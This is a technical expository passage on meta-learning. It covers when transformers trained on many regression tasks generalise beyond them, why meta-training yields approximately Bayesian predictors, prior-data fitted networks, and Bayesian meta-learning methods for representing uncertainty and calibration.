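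The transformer did better than the specialist even when Raventós and colleagues gave the specialist a blurred list, with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks. This counts against the explanation that the network simply can't store so many vectors precisely and blurs them together. They suggest that something in the training process favours the general solution. In line with this, weight decay lowered the threshold, while for small networks greater size raised it. The threshold also rose with the number of coefficients, to about 2¹⁶ tasks with 32 coefficients. Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the transformer departs from the optimal learner for its actual training tasks, though it is close to the Bayesian learner for the wider Gaussian.

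*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) had already reported similar transitions between memorising and generalising as the number of tasks and model size varied. In some settings, meta-training failed altogether.

### The range of training tasks

In the regression experiments, the new tasks came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when training leaves out a whole region of possible tasks.

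Goddard and colleagues again used linear functions, now with ten coefficients and 50 examples per context. The coefficient vectors w all had length one, so they lay on the surface of a sphere. The researchers picked a fixed direction as the pole and trained each transformer only on vectors within an angle φ of it, a region called a cap. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at 180°. They trained 12 models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and drew a new vector for every training sequence. Then they tested each model on vectors from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole, up to the opposite side.

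Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° were specialists. They predicted well for new vectors inside their cap and increasingly badly outside it, though models with caps of at least 45° had some success there. Models trained on caps of about 120° or more did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where vectors were at least 55° from any in the 120° cap. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the labels, the transition moved to about 135°.

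A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the cap could not do this. At best, it could choose the vector in the cap closest to the true one. With standard normal inputs, a vector 55° away gives a mean squared error of 0.85, while always predicting zero gives 1. The transformers succeeded because they did not match the optimal learner for their training distribution, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

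The specialists failed on unfamiliar tasks, but inside their own caps they beat ordinary least squares when they had only a few examples, because they had learned roughly where the solution would lie. The general models performed much like least squares.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap already covers about 94% of the sphere, which makes the threshold less impressive. But the transition stayed near 120° with three coefficients, where the cap covers only 75%. Varying the network's depth from two to ten layers did not move the transition either.

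To separate the range of tasks from their number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models, combining the 12 caps with between 4 and 2,048 fixed training vectors. They found three outcomes:

- **Too few vectors.** The models fitted the training tasks and failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
- **Many vectors from a narrow cap.** The models generalised inside the cap but not beyond it.
- **Many vectors from a wide cap.** The models generalised to the whole sphere.

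More tasks therefore could not make up for a range that was much too narrow. Near the boundary between the last two outcomes, however, the range needed depended partly on the number of vectors.

Similar transitions appeared outside linear regression, at thresholds that depended on the problem. In a classification problem where the label was the sign of w·x, the transition came at about 135°. Goddard and colleagues also used small neural networks with 12 weights as the functions to learn. When they drew all 12 weights from a single sphere, the transition came at about 60°, although errors still varied somewhat between test regions. When they drew each layer's weights from a separate sphere, it came at about 135°.

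*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on such generalisation for a simplified one-layer transformer. The training vectors come from several subspaces, each covering only some of the possible directions. Given long contexts, the trained model reaches the lowest possible error on any combination of those directions, including combinations that had zero probability in training. If the test vectors tilt out of the combined space by an angle θ, the error rises by q sin²θ, where q is the number of dimensions that the training vectors span. The variance of the noiseless labels is also q, so the model leaves a quarter of that variance unexplained at 30° and does no better than always predicting zero at 90°. Longer contexts don't reduce this added error. Experiments with an ordinary transformer showed the same pattern.

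Kwon and colleagues propose that models appear to succeed outside the training distribution when the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. Earlier work cited by Goddard and colleagues agrees with this, as transformers failed on vectors at right angles to all the training vectors. But span can't be the whole explanation, because even a 15° cap contains vectors that together span all ten dimensions, and the models trained on it still failed outside it.

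These experiments vary only the task vector. Goddard and colleagues also restricted the inputs x to a cap while drawing w from the whole sphere, and found a less clear transition at about 105°. They cite other studies in which transformers mostly failed when the form of the relationship between inputs and labels changed, even after training on diverse tasks. For linear functions, the angle between two task vectors measures how different the tasks are, but most real problems have no such obvious measure, so it is hard for a developer to judge in advance whether a set of training tasks is broad enough.

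## Why meta-training produces approximately Bayesian predictors

The coin learner knew the mint and applied Bayes' rule. A meta-trained network receives only many sequences of flips, without the rule or a description of the mint. Its forecasts still tend towards those Bayes' rule would give, because those have the lowest average loss on such sequences. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed this argument for networks with memory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, and Genewein and colleagues give a compact version in their work on hidden switch points.

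### The mixture behind the training data

Each training sequence arises in two steps. The training program draws a task τ from the task distribution ψ, and then τ generates a sequence x. For the mint that strikes two kinds of coin, τ is the kind of coin, ψ(τ) is 0.5 for each kind, and x might be two heads in a row. The network sees x but not τ, so from its side the sequences follow the *mixture*

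ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x)

where τ(x) is the probability that task τ produces x, and the sum runs over all tasks. For two heads, ξ(x) = 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34.

This average over coins implies forecasts that adapt to earlier flips. Of 1,000 two-flip sequences from the mint, about 500 start with heads, and about 340 of those have a second heads. After one heads, the best forecast of another is therefore 340/500, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, because one heads makes the heads-heavy coin 80% likely, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This forecast is the *posterior predictive*, the average of each task's forecast weighted by that task's posterior probability. The network can learn it without calculating a posterior, because the training sequences contain the right frequencies.

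To turn this into a proof, let ρ(x) be the probability that a predictor ρ gives to a whole sequence, which is the product of its forecasts for each observation in turn. Training minimises the *log loss*, −log ρ(x). With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a 50% forecast of a coin flip always costs one bit. On average over sequences from the mixture, the loss of ρ exceeds the loss of ξ by

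E[−log ρ(x) + log ξ(x)] = Σ ξ(x) log(ξ(x)/ρ(x)) = D_KL(ξ‖ρ)

where E denotes that average and the middle sum runs over all sequences. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = ξ. The reason is that the natural logarithm of any number t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = ρ(x)/ξ(x) and averaging over the mixture shows that −D_KL is at most Σρ(x) − Σξ(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

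So the mixture is the only optimal predictor. After one heads, it gives heads a 68% chance. Forecasting 50%, as if the flip had not been seen, raises the average loss by 0.096 bits, and forecasting 80%, as if the likelier coin were certain, raises it by 0.058 bits.

The argument applies to more than coins. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) applies it to tasks that are computer programs, each of which outputs a sequence. The argument also applies to agents trained to maximize expected reward instead of minimizing log loss. Ortega and colleagues explain that these agents are harder to train because the developer usually has no examples of optimal actions and the agent has to improve its own policy while it learns to adapt.

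An exact Bayesian calculation has to sum over all possible tasks for every new sequence, which is often infeasible. In *amortised inference*, meta-training does this work in advance, and the trained network then produces each forecast in a single pass. Meta-training can take a great deal of computation.

### Forecasting a coin of unknown bias

Suppose the mint can give a coin any probability θ of landing heads. A common prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose density is proportional to θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2). This prior favours strongly biased coins over nearly fair ones. The method stays the same, except that the sum over tasks becomes an integral.

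A coin with bias θ produces a given sequence of n tosses with c heads with probability θ^c (1 − θ)^(n−c). Multiplying this by the prior gives a posterior proportional to

θ^(c−1/2) (1 − θ)^(n−c−1/2)

which is another Beta distribution, Beta(c + 1/2, n − c + 1/2). The forecast for heads is the average of θ under this posterior. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), so the forecast is

(c + 1/2) / (n + 1)

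The learner predicts as if it had already seen half a heads and half a tails. Its predicted probability of heads is 50% before any toss, 75% after one heads, and 77% after eight heads in ten tosses. This prediction approaches the coin's true bias with more tosses, but never reaches 0% or 100%.

If every bias is equally likely, the same steps give (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 67% after one flip that lands heads, compared with 68% for the mint with two kinds of coin. The three forecasts for the same flip differ, but each is optimal for the mint it was calculated for.

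The formula also shows that the network needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails, not their order. Twenty flips can produce more than a million sequences, but the number of heads can take only 21 values. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its internal states in two dimensions, the pattern closely resembled a grid of heads and tails counts. In the worst case, tasks have no such regularity, and the number of histories a network must distinguish grows exponentially with their length.

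### Two conditions and the need for memory

The proof identifies the best predictor but doesn't ensure that a trained network will match it. Genewein and colleagues state two conditions for this. *Realisability* means that some setting of the network's weights produces the Bayes-optimal forecasts, and *convergence* means that training finds that setting.

A predictor without memory fails the first condition. Genewein and colleagues define a memoryless predictor as one whose forecast can depend on the position in the sequence but not on earlier observations. With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the Bayesian forecast for heads approaches 20% for the first and 80% for the second. A memoryless predictor has to give both coins the same forecast at, for example, the fiftieth flip, so it cannot be close to both values. Their theorem generalises this to any set of tasks containing two whose expected forecasts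 stay apart. Making the network larger does not help, because it still lacks the information in the earlier flips.

The loss from having no memory never stops growing. The best memoryless forecast for this mint is 50%, which costs one bit per flip. Someone who knew the coin would pay 0.72 bits on average, so the memoryless predictor falls behind by about 28 bits in 100 flips. The Bayesian learner falls behind by at most one bit in total, however long the sequence. This follows from the mixture formula. One term of a sum of positive terms can't exceed the whole, so ξ(x) ≥ ψ(τ) τ(x), and therefore

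−log ξ(x) ≤ −log τ(x) + log(1/ψ(τ))

The last term is the most that ignorance of the task can cost, and for ψ(τ) = 0.5 it is one bit.

The theorem also applies to predictors that see only the last k observations, so using a fixed window doesn't solve the problem in principle. But Genewein and colleagues expect much better approximations in practice as k grows.

Convergence depends on the training data as well as on the optimiser. *Learning Universal Predictors* points out that the predictor with the lowest possible loss on a fixed collection of sequences reproduces the frequencies in that collection, which match the mixture only if the collection is large enough. Networks also don't always reach the optimum. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on many regression tasks did not converge in the sense used in the proof, but this made them better on new tasks.

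### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks meet the conditions. They trained ten recurrent networks on each of 14 kinds of problem with known Bayes-optimal solutions, in episodes of 20 steps. In ten of these kinds, the networks predicted coin flips, rolls of a three-sided die or draws from continuous distributions. In the other four, the networks chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

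The researchers first compared the behaviour of the trained networks with that of the exact agents. In the forecasting problems, they gave a network and the exact predictor the same observations and added up the KL divergences between their forecasts. In the slot-machine problems, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks behaved virtually identically to the exact agents. Networks with different random starting weights differed early in training but converged to the same behaviour.

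Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the networks also worked like Bayesian agents internally. For coins, the exact predictor's internal state consists of its counts of heads and tails. They trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's internal state into the exact predictor's state. The exact predictor's forecasts from the translated state closely matched the recurrent network's own. The reverse translation, from the exact predictor's states to the recurrent network's, worked less well, and the resulting outputs sometimes differed noticeably.

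Their explanation is that the networks store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the exact predictor ends in the same state after either, but the recurrent network may end in two different states. The counts alone therefore don't determine the network's state. Training rewards good forecasts and gives no direct incentive to discard useless information.

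The comparison of states is weak evidence by itself, because untrained networks often did about as well on it. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The match in outputs is more convincing, since it requires the network to use the information correctly. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the networks behave like Bayesian predictors on these problems than that they perform the same internal computation.

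Mikulik and colleagues also replaced the recurrent networks with ones that saw only a window of recent steps. Networks with short windows performed much worse. A window as long as the episode restored almost full performance on some problems, but performance levelled off lower on others.

These small problems were chosen because their exact answers are known. Later work extends the result to some harder cases, including sequences with hidden task switches. In *Universal priors* (2026), the task distribution is a distribution over priors, and a transformer estimates hidden quantities from noisy data. In tests with two, five or ten possible priors, its estimates were very close to those of the exact Bayesian method. For most realistic tasks nobody can compute the exact answer, so a network's forecasts may be good without anyone knowing how close they are to optimal.

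### Prior-data fitted networks

The same idea works for tables of data, where each task is a whole dataset. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced *prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), which are networks trained on artificial datasets to approximate the posterior predictive. The developer writes a program that generates random datasets, and this program defines the prior. Training repeats three steps:

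1. Generate a dataset of inputs x and labels y.
2. Hide some of the labels and give the network the remaining pairs D as context.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce −log q(y | x, D), where q is the network's forecast for a hidden label.

Müller and colleagues proved that the average of this loss equals the average KL divergence from the true posterior predictive to q, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network. Their proof is the mixture argument applied to datasets instead of sequences. After training, the user supplies a real table as context, and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass.

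Training a PFN only requires the developer to generate data from the prior, whereas standard Bayesian methods usually also need a formula for how probable the data are under each possible task. PFNs therefore allow priors that would otherwise be impractical. They are also fast. On one problem without an exact solution, the PFN was more than 200 times faster than the quickest standard approximation and made better forecasts.

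Realisability is again a constraint. In *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the original PFN design fails on coin flips when every toss in the context is heads. Under the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, for instance, the forecast should rise from 75% after one heads to 95% after ten. But the network treats the context as an unordered set and combines its entries by weighted averaging. The average of ten identical entries is the same as one of them, so the network can't count the tosses. A later version works around this by adding random noise to the inputs, which makes identical entries distinguishable.

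Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions for which the exact forecast is known. They constructed transformer weights that make each layer carry out one step of an iterative calculation of the forecast's mean and variance. The error in both falls exponentially with the number of layers. This proves that suitable weights exist for a simplified transformer, but it doesn't prove that training finds them.

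The first version of TabPFN, the best-known family of PFNs, handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the current version handles a million rows and 6,000 columns, and its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. It also ranks first overall on a benchmark that includes test data from unseen groups, such as a new hospital, or from later periods. Tuned conventional networks still do better on those two kinds of test, although Prior Labs reports that the difference disappears for tables of up to 100,000 rows. Among other changes from the previous version, the developers adjusted the synthetic prior, partly towards grouped data.

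### An average over the training distribution

The excess loss D_KL(ξ‖ρ) weights each sequence by ξ(x), its probability under the training mixture. Bad forecasts after sequences that the mixture rarely produces therefore add almost nothing to the training loss. Ortega and colleagues add that minimising the average loss does not account for variation around that average, which can make a predictor brittle when its model of the world is wrong.

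The bound log(1/ψ(τ)) still limits the loss on rare tasks. If one coin in a thousand is of an unusual kind, the Bayesian learner loses at most about ten bits more on it than a predictor that recognises it at once. The bound grows without limit as ψ(τ) approaches zero, and it gives no guarantee when ψ(τ) is zero.

With a continuous prior such as Beta(1/2, 1/2), every exact bias has zero probability, but this is harmless because any small interval around it has positive probability. Genewein and colleagues therefore call a task "substantially novel" only if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. They add that novelty is hard to judge for the largest language models, because nobody can write down their training distribution.

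A fair coin is such a task for a network trained only on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. A fair coin gives between 45 and 55 heads in 100 flips about 73% of the time, while the training coins do so about once in 70 million sequences. Exact Bayesian inference would usually settle on one of the two known coins. The network has had practically no training on such sequences, so the proof doesn't imply that the network makes the same mistake.

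It may do better, as the transformers trained on many regression tasks did, or it may do worse. Müller and colleagues observe that PFNs sometimes generalise to datasets outside their prior and sometimes approximate poorly within it. They describe why the poor approximations occur as an open question.

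## How Bayesian meta-learning represents uncertainty about a task

If a mint's coins are equally likely to have a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads, a learner that knows this gives heads a 50% chance before the first flip, as does someone who knows that a coin is fair. A few flips would improve the first forecast but not the second. If a network outputs only the 50%, a developer can't tell the two cases apart. Bayesian meta-learning methods keep an explicit posterior over tasks, from which a developer can calculate how much of the uncertainty more data would remove.

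### The hierarchical model

The usual model has three levels. Parameters θ, shared by all tasks, describe the task distribution. Each task has its own parameters φ, drawn from p(φ | θ), and the task's data come from a distribution that depends on φ. If each task is a coin from the same mint, φ is the coin's bias and θ describes how bias varies among the mint's coins. For a neural network, φ may be the weights for one task, and θ the mean and variance of those weights across tasks.

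If the learner knows θ, its forecast for an output y at input x, given context D, is the posterior predictive

p(y | x, D, θ) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D, θ) dφ

If the learner doesn't know θ, it also averages over the posterior for θ, which depends on the data from earlier tasks. The learner can therefore be unsure which coin it has, what the mint produces, or both. Flips of the current coin mainly reduce its uncertainty about that coin, and flips of other coins reduce its uncertainty about the mint.

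### Epistemic uncertainty as mutual information

Jose, Park and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning*, start from a formula that splits the uncertainty of the best possible forecast into two parts:

H(Y | X, D) = H(Y | X, φ) + I(Y; φ | X, D)

H is entropy, which here equals the lowest achievable average log loss. The first term on the right is the loss that would remain if the learner knew φ, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the outcome and the task parameters, given the context. It measures epistemic uncertainty, which is the amount by which learning φ would reduce the loss.

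For the mint with two kinds of coin, total uncertainty before any flips is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. After one heads, the predicted probability of heads is 68% and total uncertainty is 0.90 bits. The aleatoric part is still 0.72, so the epistemic part has fallen to 0.18. If the second flip is tails, the two kinds of coin are equally likely again and the epistemic part rises back to 0.28. The formula averages over all possible contexts. More data never increases this average epistemic uncertainty, but a particular observation can increase epistemic uncertainty.

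### A Gaussian example

Suppose each task is an unknown number φ drawn from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation is φ plus noise, also from N(0, 1). After n observations with average ȳ, Bayes' rule gives

φ | D ~ N(nȳ/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1))

and the predictive variance for the next observation is 1 + 1/(n + 1). The 1 is the noise, which is aleatoric, and 1/(n + 1) is the epistemic part. Before any data, the predictive variance is 2, half of it epistemic. After four observations it is 1.2, of which 0.2 is epistemic. In bits, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 1/(n + 1)), which falls from 0.5 to 0.13.

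After four observations, the posterior mean is 0.8ȳ. The prior has the same effect as one extra observation of 0. The posterior variance depends on the number of observations but not on their values. This is correct for tasks drawn from N(0, 1) but causes problems when a task comes from a different distribution.

### Uncertainty about the prior

Now suppose the learner knows that task means have variance 1, but has no initial information about their average, θ. It has m observations from each of N earlier tasks. The average observation in each task has variance 1 + 1/m around θ, so the posterior variance of θ is (1 + 1/m)/N. With 25 tasks and four observations of each, the posterior variance is 0.05.

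For a new task, the predictive variance before any data from that task is then 2.05, with 1 from the noise, 1 from the unknown task and 0.05 from the unknown prior. More earlier tasks would shrink the 0.05 but would not remove the uncertainty about the new task's own mean. Four observations of the new task reduce the predictive variance to 1.202, almost the same as with a known prior. With only one earlier task instead of 25, the predictive variance would be 3.25 before any data from the new task and 1.225 after four observations. Uncertainty about the prior therefore matters most when there are few earlier tasks and few observations of the new one.

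Jose and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the new task also has m observations, its epistemic uncertainty is at most

I(θ; D₁, …, D_N)/(Nm) + I(φ; D | θ)/m

The first term comes from the prior and the second from the task. Under smoothness conditions, the first term shrinks in proportion to log(N)/N for fixed m, and the second in proportion to log(m)/m. Infinitely many earlier tasks would remove only the first term. The bound is loose, giving 0.29 bits in the Gaussian example with a known prior and four observations, where the true value is 0.13 bits.

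Earlier tasks also help more when the tasks are more alike. Jose and colleagues simulated tasks that were small neural networks, with weights scattered around a shared unknown mean. When the variance of the weights was 0.01, data from earlier tasks clearly lowered the excess loss on a new one. The benefit over learning each task separately was marginal at a variance of 1, because the shared mean is then a poor estimate of any one network's weights.

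The analysis assumes that the model is correct and the inference is exact. Jose and colleagues note that, in practice, most methods use a single best estimate of θ. These methods represent uncertainty about the task but not about the prior.

### Bayesian regression on learned features

The Gaussian example has an exact solution because the unknown quantity enters linearly and the noise is Gaussian. ALPaCA, an algorithm from Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, preserves both properties in a neural network. The network converts an input x into a list of features h(x), and the output is a weighted sum of these features plus noise. For a single output,

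y = kᵀh(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²) and k ~ N(k₀, σ²Λ₀⁻¹)

The weights k differ between tasks and play the role of φ. The matrix Λ₀ expresses how precisely the prior determines them. Each new observation (xₜ, yₜ) changes two running totals:

Λₜ = Λₜ₋₁ + h(xₜ)h(xₜ)ᵀ

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + h(xₜ)yₜ, starting from q₀ = Λ₀k₀

The posterior mean of the weights is kₜ = Λₜ⁻¹qₜ. The forecast at a new input x has mean kₜᵀh(x) and variance σ²(1 + h(x)ᵀΛₜ⁻¹h(x)). With one constant feature h = 1, σ² = 1, Λ₀ = 1 and k₀ = 0, four observations give Λ₄ = 5 and a forecast variance of 1.2, as in the example above.

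Inverting Λₜ afresh each time would be slow, so the algorithm updates the inverse directly. Writing g for Λₜ₋₁⁻¹h(xₜ),

Λₜ⁻¹ = Λₜ₋₁⁻¹ − ggᵀ / (1 + h(xₜ)ᵀg)

The cost of each update then grows with the square of the number of features instead of the cube.

During meta-training, the program draws a task and a random context length, calculates the posterior with these equations, and measures the log loss on later observations from the same task. Gradient descent then adjusts the network, k₀ and Λ₀ together. After meta-training, these stay fixed as point estimates, and only k is treated as uncertain. The 2018 paper assumes that the noise variance σ² is known, while a later description by Harrison and colleagues includes it among the meta-learned parameters.

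Harrison and colleagues tested the method on sine curves with varying amplitude and phase. A single observation also reduced the uncertainty at points a whole number of half-wavelengths away, and after five observations the estimated variance was close to zero. They compared this with a network that had the same Bayesian last layer but was not trained to adapt to contexts. Its variance also shrank as data arrived, but its predictions were wrong. The update equations are exact only if the true function is a weighted sum of the features, and meta-training makes this approximately true.

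ALPaCA's forecast is always a single bell curve. In data from human drivers, who either stayed in their lane or changed it, the forecasts improved more slowly with context than in the other experiments. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the two distinct outcomes may explain this.

Another limitation of standard Bayesian models is that a new input does not change the posterior over the parameters until its label is known (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*). In ALPaCA, an unfamiliar input can therefore increase the predictive variance only through its features h(x), and the variance stays low if the network gives that input familiar features. Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that depends on the new input.

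### Probabilistic and ensemble versions of MAML

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) interprets MAML's gradient steps from the shared starting point θ as approximate inference in the hierarchical model. In the Gaussian example, if the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the starting point is 0, one gradient step of size 0.2 on four observations gives φ = 0.8ȳ, which equals the posterior mean. Taking only a few gradient steps keeps φ near the starting point, much as a prior would.

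But MAML predicts from this single value, so its predictive variance would be 1, the variance of the noise alone, instead of 1.2. Both φ and θ are point estimates, and several methods replace one or the other with a distribution.

Grant and colleagues' own extension uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the adapted weights based on the curvature of the loss there. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019), in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*, object that the matrix this requires is hard to compute for large networks.

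*Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) introduced PLATIPUS, which learns a distribution over the weights from which MAML starts. For a new task, it moves the mean of this distribution by gradient steps on the context, adds random noise, and runs ordinary MAML from the result. Repeating this produces several adapted networks, and how much their predictions differ indicates epistemic uncertainty. Each starting point still gives only a point estimate of the task weights.

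Finn and colleagues tested PLATIPUS on ambiguous classification problems with photographs of faces. The positive examples shared three attributes, such as wearing a hat, but the true rule used only two, so three rules fitted equally well, one for each pair of attributes. MAML always found just one of these rules. PLATIPUS found 1.94 on average, and its accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 89.0% for MAML. MAML with untrained noise added to its gradients found 1.89, but its accuracy fell to 84.3%. However, the variance of the noise in PLATIPUS is the same for every context, and Finn and colleagues acknowledge that this may work poorly when some tasks are more ambiguous than others.

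Bayesian MAML, from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, represents the posterior over φ with M copies of the network, called particles. Each particle moves according to

φ ← φ + (η/M) Σⱼ [s(φⱼ, φ) ∇log p(φⱼ | D) + ∇s(φⱼ, φ)]

where η is the step size, s measures the similarity of two particles, and the gradients are with respect to φⱼ. The first term moves particles towards weights that fit the context and the prior, with nearby particles influencing each other most. The second pushes particles apart, so that they don't all settle on the same answer. With one particle the method reduces to MAML. The particles can represent several separate explanations, which a single Gaussian can't, but the computer has to store M networks or share some weights between them. Their starting positions are point estimates.

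Kim and colleagues noticed that fitting these starting positions directly to the held-out data could still cause overfitting to the training tasks. They therefore let a second set of particles take extra steps that also use the held-out data, and train the starting positions so that the first set ends up close to the second. The target is then an approximate posterior instead of the best fit to the held-out data.

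Nguyen and colleagues' method, VAMPIRE, gives every task weight a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. Gradient steps on the context adjust both, so as to reduce

D_KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ | θ)) + E_q[−log p(D | φ)]

The first term penalises moving away from the prior, and the second penalises a poor fit to the context. This is *variational inference*, which turns finding a posterior into an optimisation problem. Only φ is uncertain, since the prior's means and variances, which make up θ, are point estimates.

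VAMPIRE approximates the posterior over weights with Gaussians that ignore correlations between them, and such approximations tend to be too narrow. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a Gaussian posterior, the best approximation of this kind gives each only 19% of its true variance. Meta-training may partly compensate, because it rewards good predictions on held-out data.

### Neural processes

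The MAML variants run an optimisation for every new task. A *neural process* amortises this step. In the latent-variable version, from *Neural Processes* (2018), an encoder network maps the context to a distribution over a list of numbers z. The order of the observations doesn't affect this distribution. A decoder network then takes a sample of z and a new input and makes a forecast. Repeating this with many samples gives the posterior predictive.

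*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) describes z as an encoding of the task, so z plays the role of φ. The weights of both networks are point estimates. In the Gaussian example, the encoder would have to learn from training tasks to output a mean of 0.8ȳ and a variance of 0.2 after four observations, whereas ALPaCA computes these values with a formula. A neural process is more flexible because its forecasts need not be Gaussian and its uncertainty can depend on the observed values. However, its uncertainty is not guaranteed to shrink at the right rate.

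The prior in a neural process is also implicit. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) explain in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* that the same weights encode the prior and carry out the inference. If there are too few training tasks, the prior overfits, and a developer can't restrain it without also harming the inference.

In their alternative, z is all the decoder's weights, with an explicit Gaussian prior. For each layer, an inference network converts every observation in the context into an artificial target and a noise level. The method then updates that layer's weights with the same kind of regression formula that ALPaCA applies to its last layer, samples them, and moves to the next layer. It represents uncertainty about all the decoder's weights but uses point estimates for the prior's parameters and the inference networks. When there are few training tasks,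 the developer can fix the prior for some of the weights and learn it only for the rest.

### A distribution over priors

PACOH, from Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, treats the prior itself as uncertain. The developer chooses a *hyper-prior* p(θ), a distribution over possible priors, and the data from N training tasks turn it into a *hyper-posterior*. With the settings that Rothfuss and colleagues use for their Gaussian-process version, and m observations per task, this is

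Q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × [p(D₁ | θ) × … × p(D_N | θ)]^(1/(m + 1))

Here p(Dᵢ | θ) is the probability of a task's data under that prior, averaged over φ. Bayes' rule would give the same formula with an exponent of 1. PACOH therefore leaves more uncertainty about the prior. If the hyper-prior is very broad, PACOH's variance for θ in the Gaussian example with 25 earlier tasks and four observations of each would be 0.25, compared with 0.05 under Bayes' rule.

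The exponent comes from a *PAC-Bayesian* bound, an upper limit on the expected error on new tasks that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The bound adds two kinds of penalty to the average training error. One grows as the hyper-posterior moves away from the hyper-prior, and the other as each task's posterior moves away from its prior. The formula above gives the hyper-posterior that minimizes the bound. The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. With these settings, the bound stays some distance above the true error even with unlimited data. Other settings close the gap, but their penalties shrink more slowly.

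In practice, PACOH represents the hyper-posterior with a set of particles, each a complete prior. For each prior, it calculates a posterior over φ, exactly for Gaussian processes and approximately for neural networks. PACOH therefore treats both θ and φ as uncertain but keeps the hyper-prior fixed.

This matters most when there are few training tasks, because a single best-fitting prior can overfit to them. Rothfuss and colleagues compared PACOH with a method that learned one Gaussian-process prior without a hyper-prior. With fewer than about 100 training tasks, that method did much better on its training tasks than on new ones, while PACOH did almost equally well on both. Collections of real tasks are often that small. For example, *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025), which fine-tunes language models with 7 and 8 billion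 parameters, has 34 training tasks in one of its main settings.

### Calibration within the training distribution

A forecaster is *calibrated* if outcomes it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. A forecaster that ignores epistemic uncertainty is overconfident. In the Gaussian example, suppose a learner had the right mean but reported only the noise variance. Its 95% intervals would contain 83% of outcomes before it saw any data, and 93% after four observations.

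Exact Bayesian forecasts are calibrated on average over the task distribution, but not for every task. Before any data, the correct 95% interval runs from −2.77 to 2.77. For a task with φ = 2, which is unusual but well within the distribution, this interval contains only 78% of observations. A forecast can also be calibrated without being useful. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated for the mint with two kinds of coin, but it doesn't use the results of earlier flips.

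The usual measure of a classifier's calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared VAMPIRE with PLATIPUS, Bayesian MAML and other methods on 15,504 unseen image-classification tasks with one example per class. VAMPIRE had the lowest ECE, though memory limits restricted Bayesian MAML to eight particles. In a regression test, VAMPIRE and PLATIPUS performed about equally well.

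Rothfuss and colleagues obtained worse results for the earlier methods when they compared them with an ordinary Bayesian neural network that had a standard prior and no meta-training. Neural processes had a higher average calibration error than this baseline on all five regression problems, and Bayesian MAML did on four, though some of the differences were within the variation between runs. PACOH's neural-network version had a lower error than the baseline on all five. On data from a free-electron laser, its error was 0.027, compared with 0.085 for the baseline, 0.115 for Bayesian MAML and 0.131 for the neural process. On one medical problem, however, a standard Gaussian process without meta-training had the lowest error. A meta-learned prior can therefore make uncertainty estimates worse, even on new tasks from the training distribution.

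Recent applications still show mixed results, and Rochussen and Fortuin describe accurate uncertainty estimation in neural networks as a generally unsolved problem. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.64 for a deterministic meta-learner and 0.39 for a Bayesian one, which is much lower but still large. The two scored almost identically in-sample but differed in forecasts far from the observed part of a patient's history, where the deterministic version put nearly all its probability on a single disease score.

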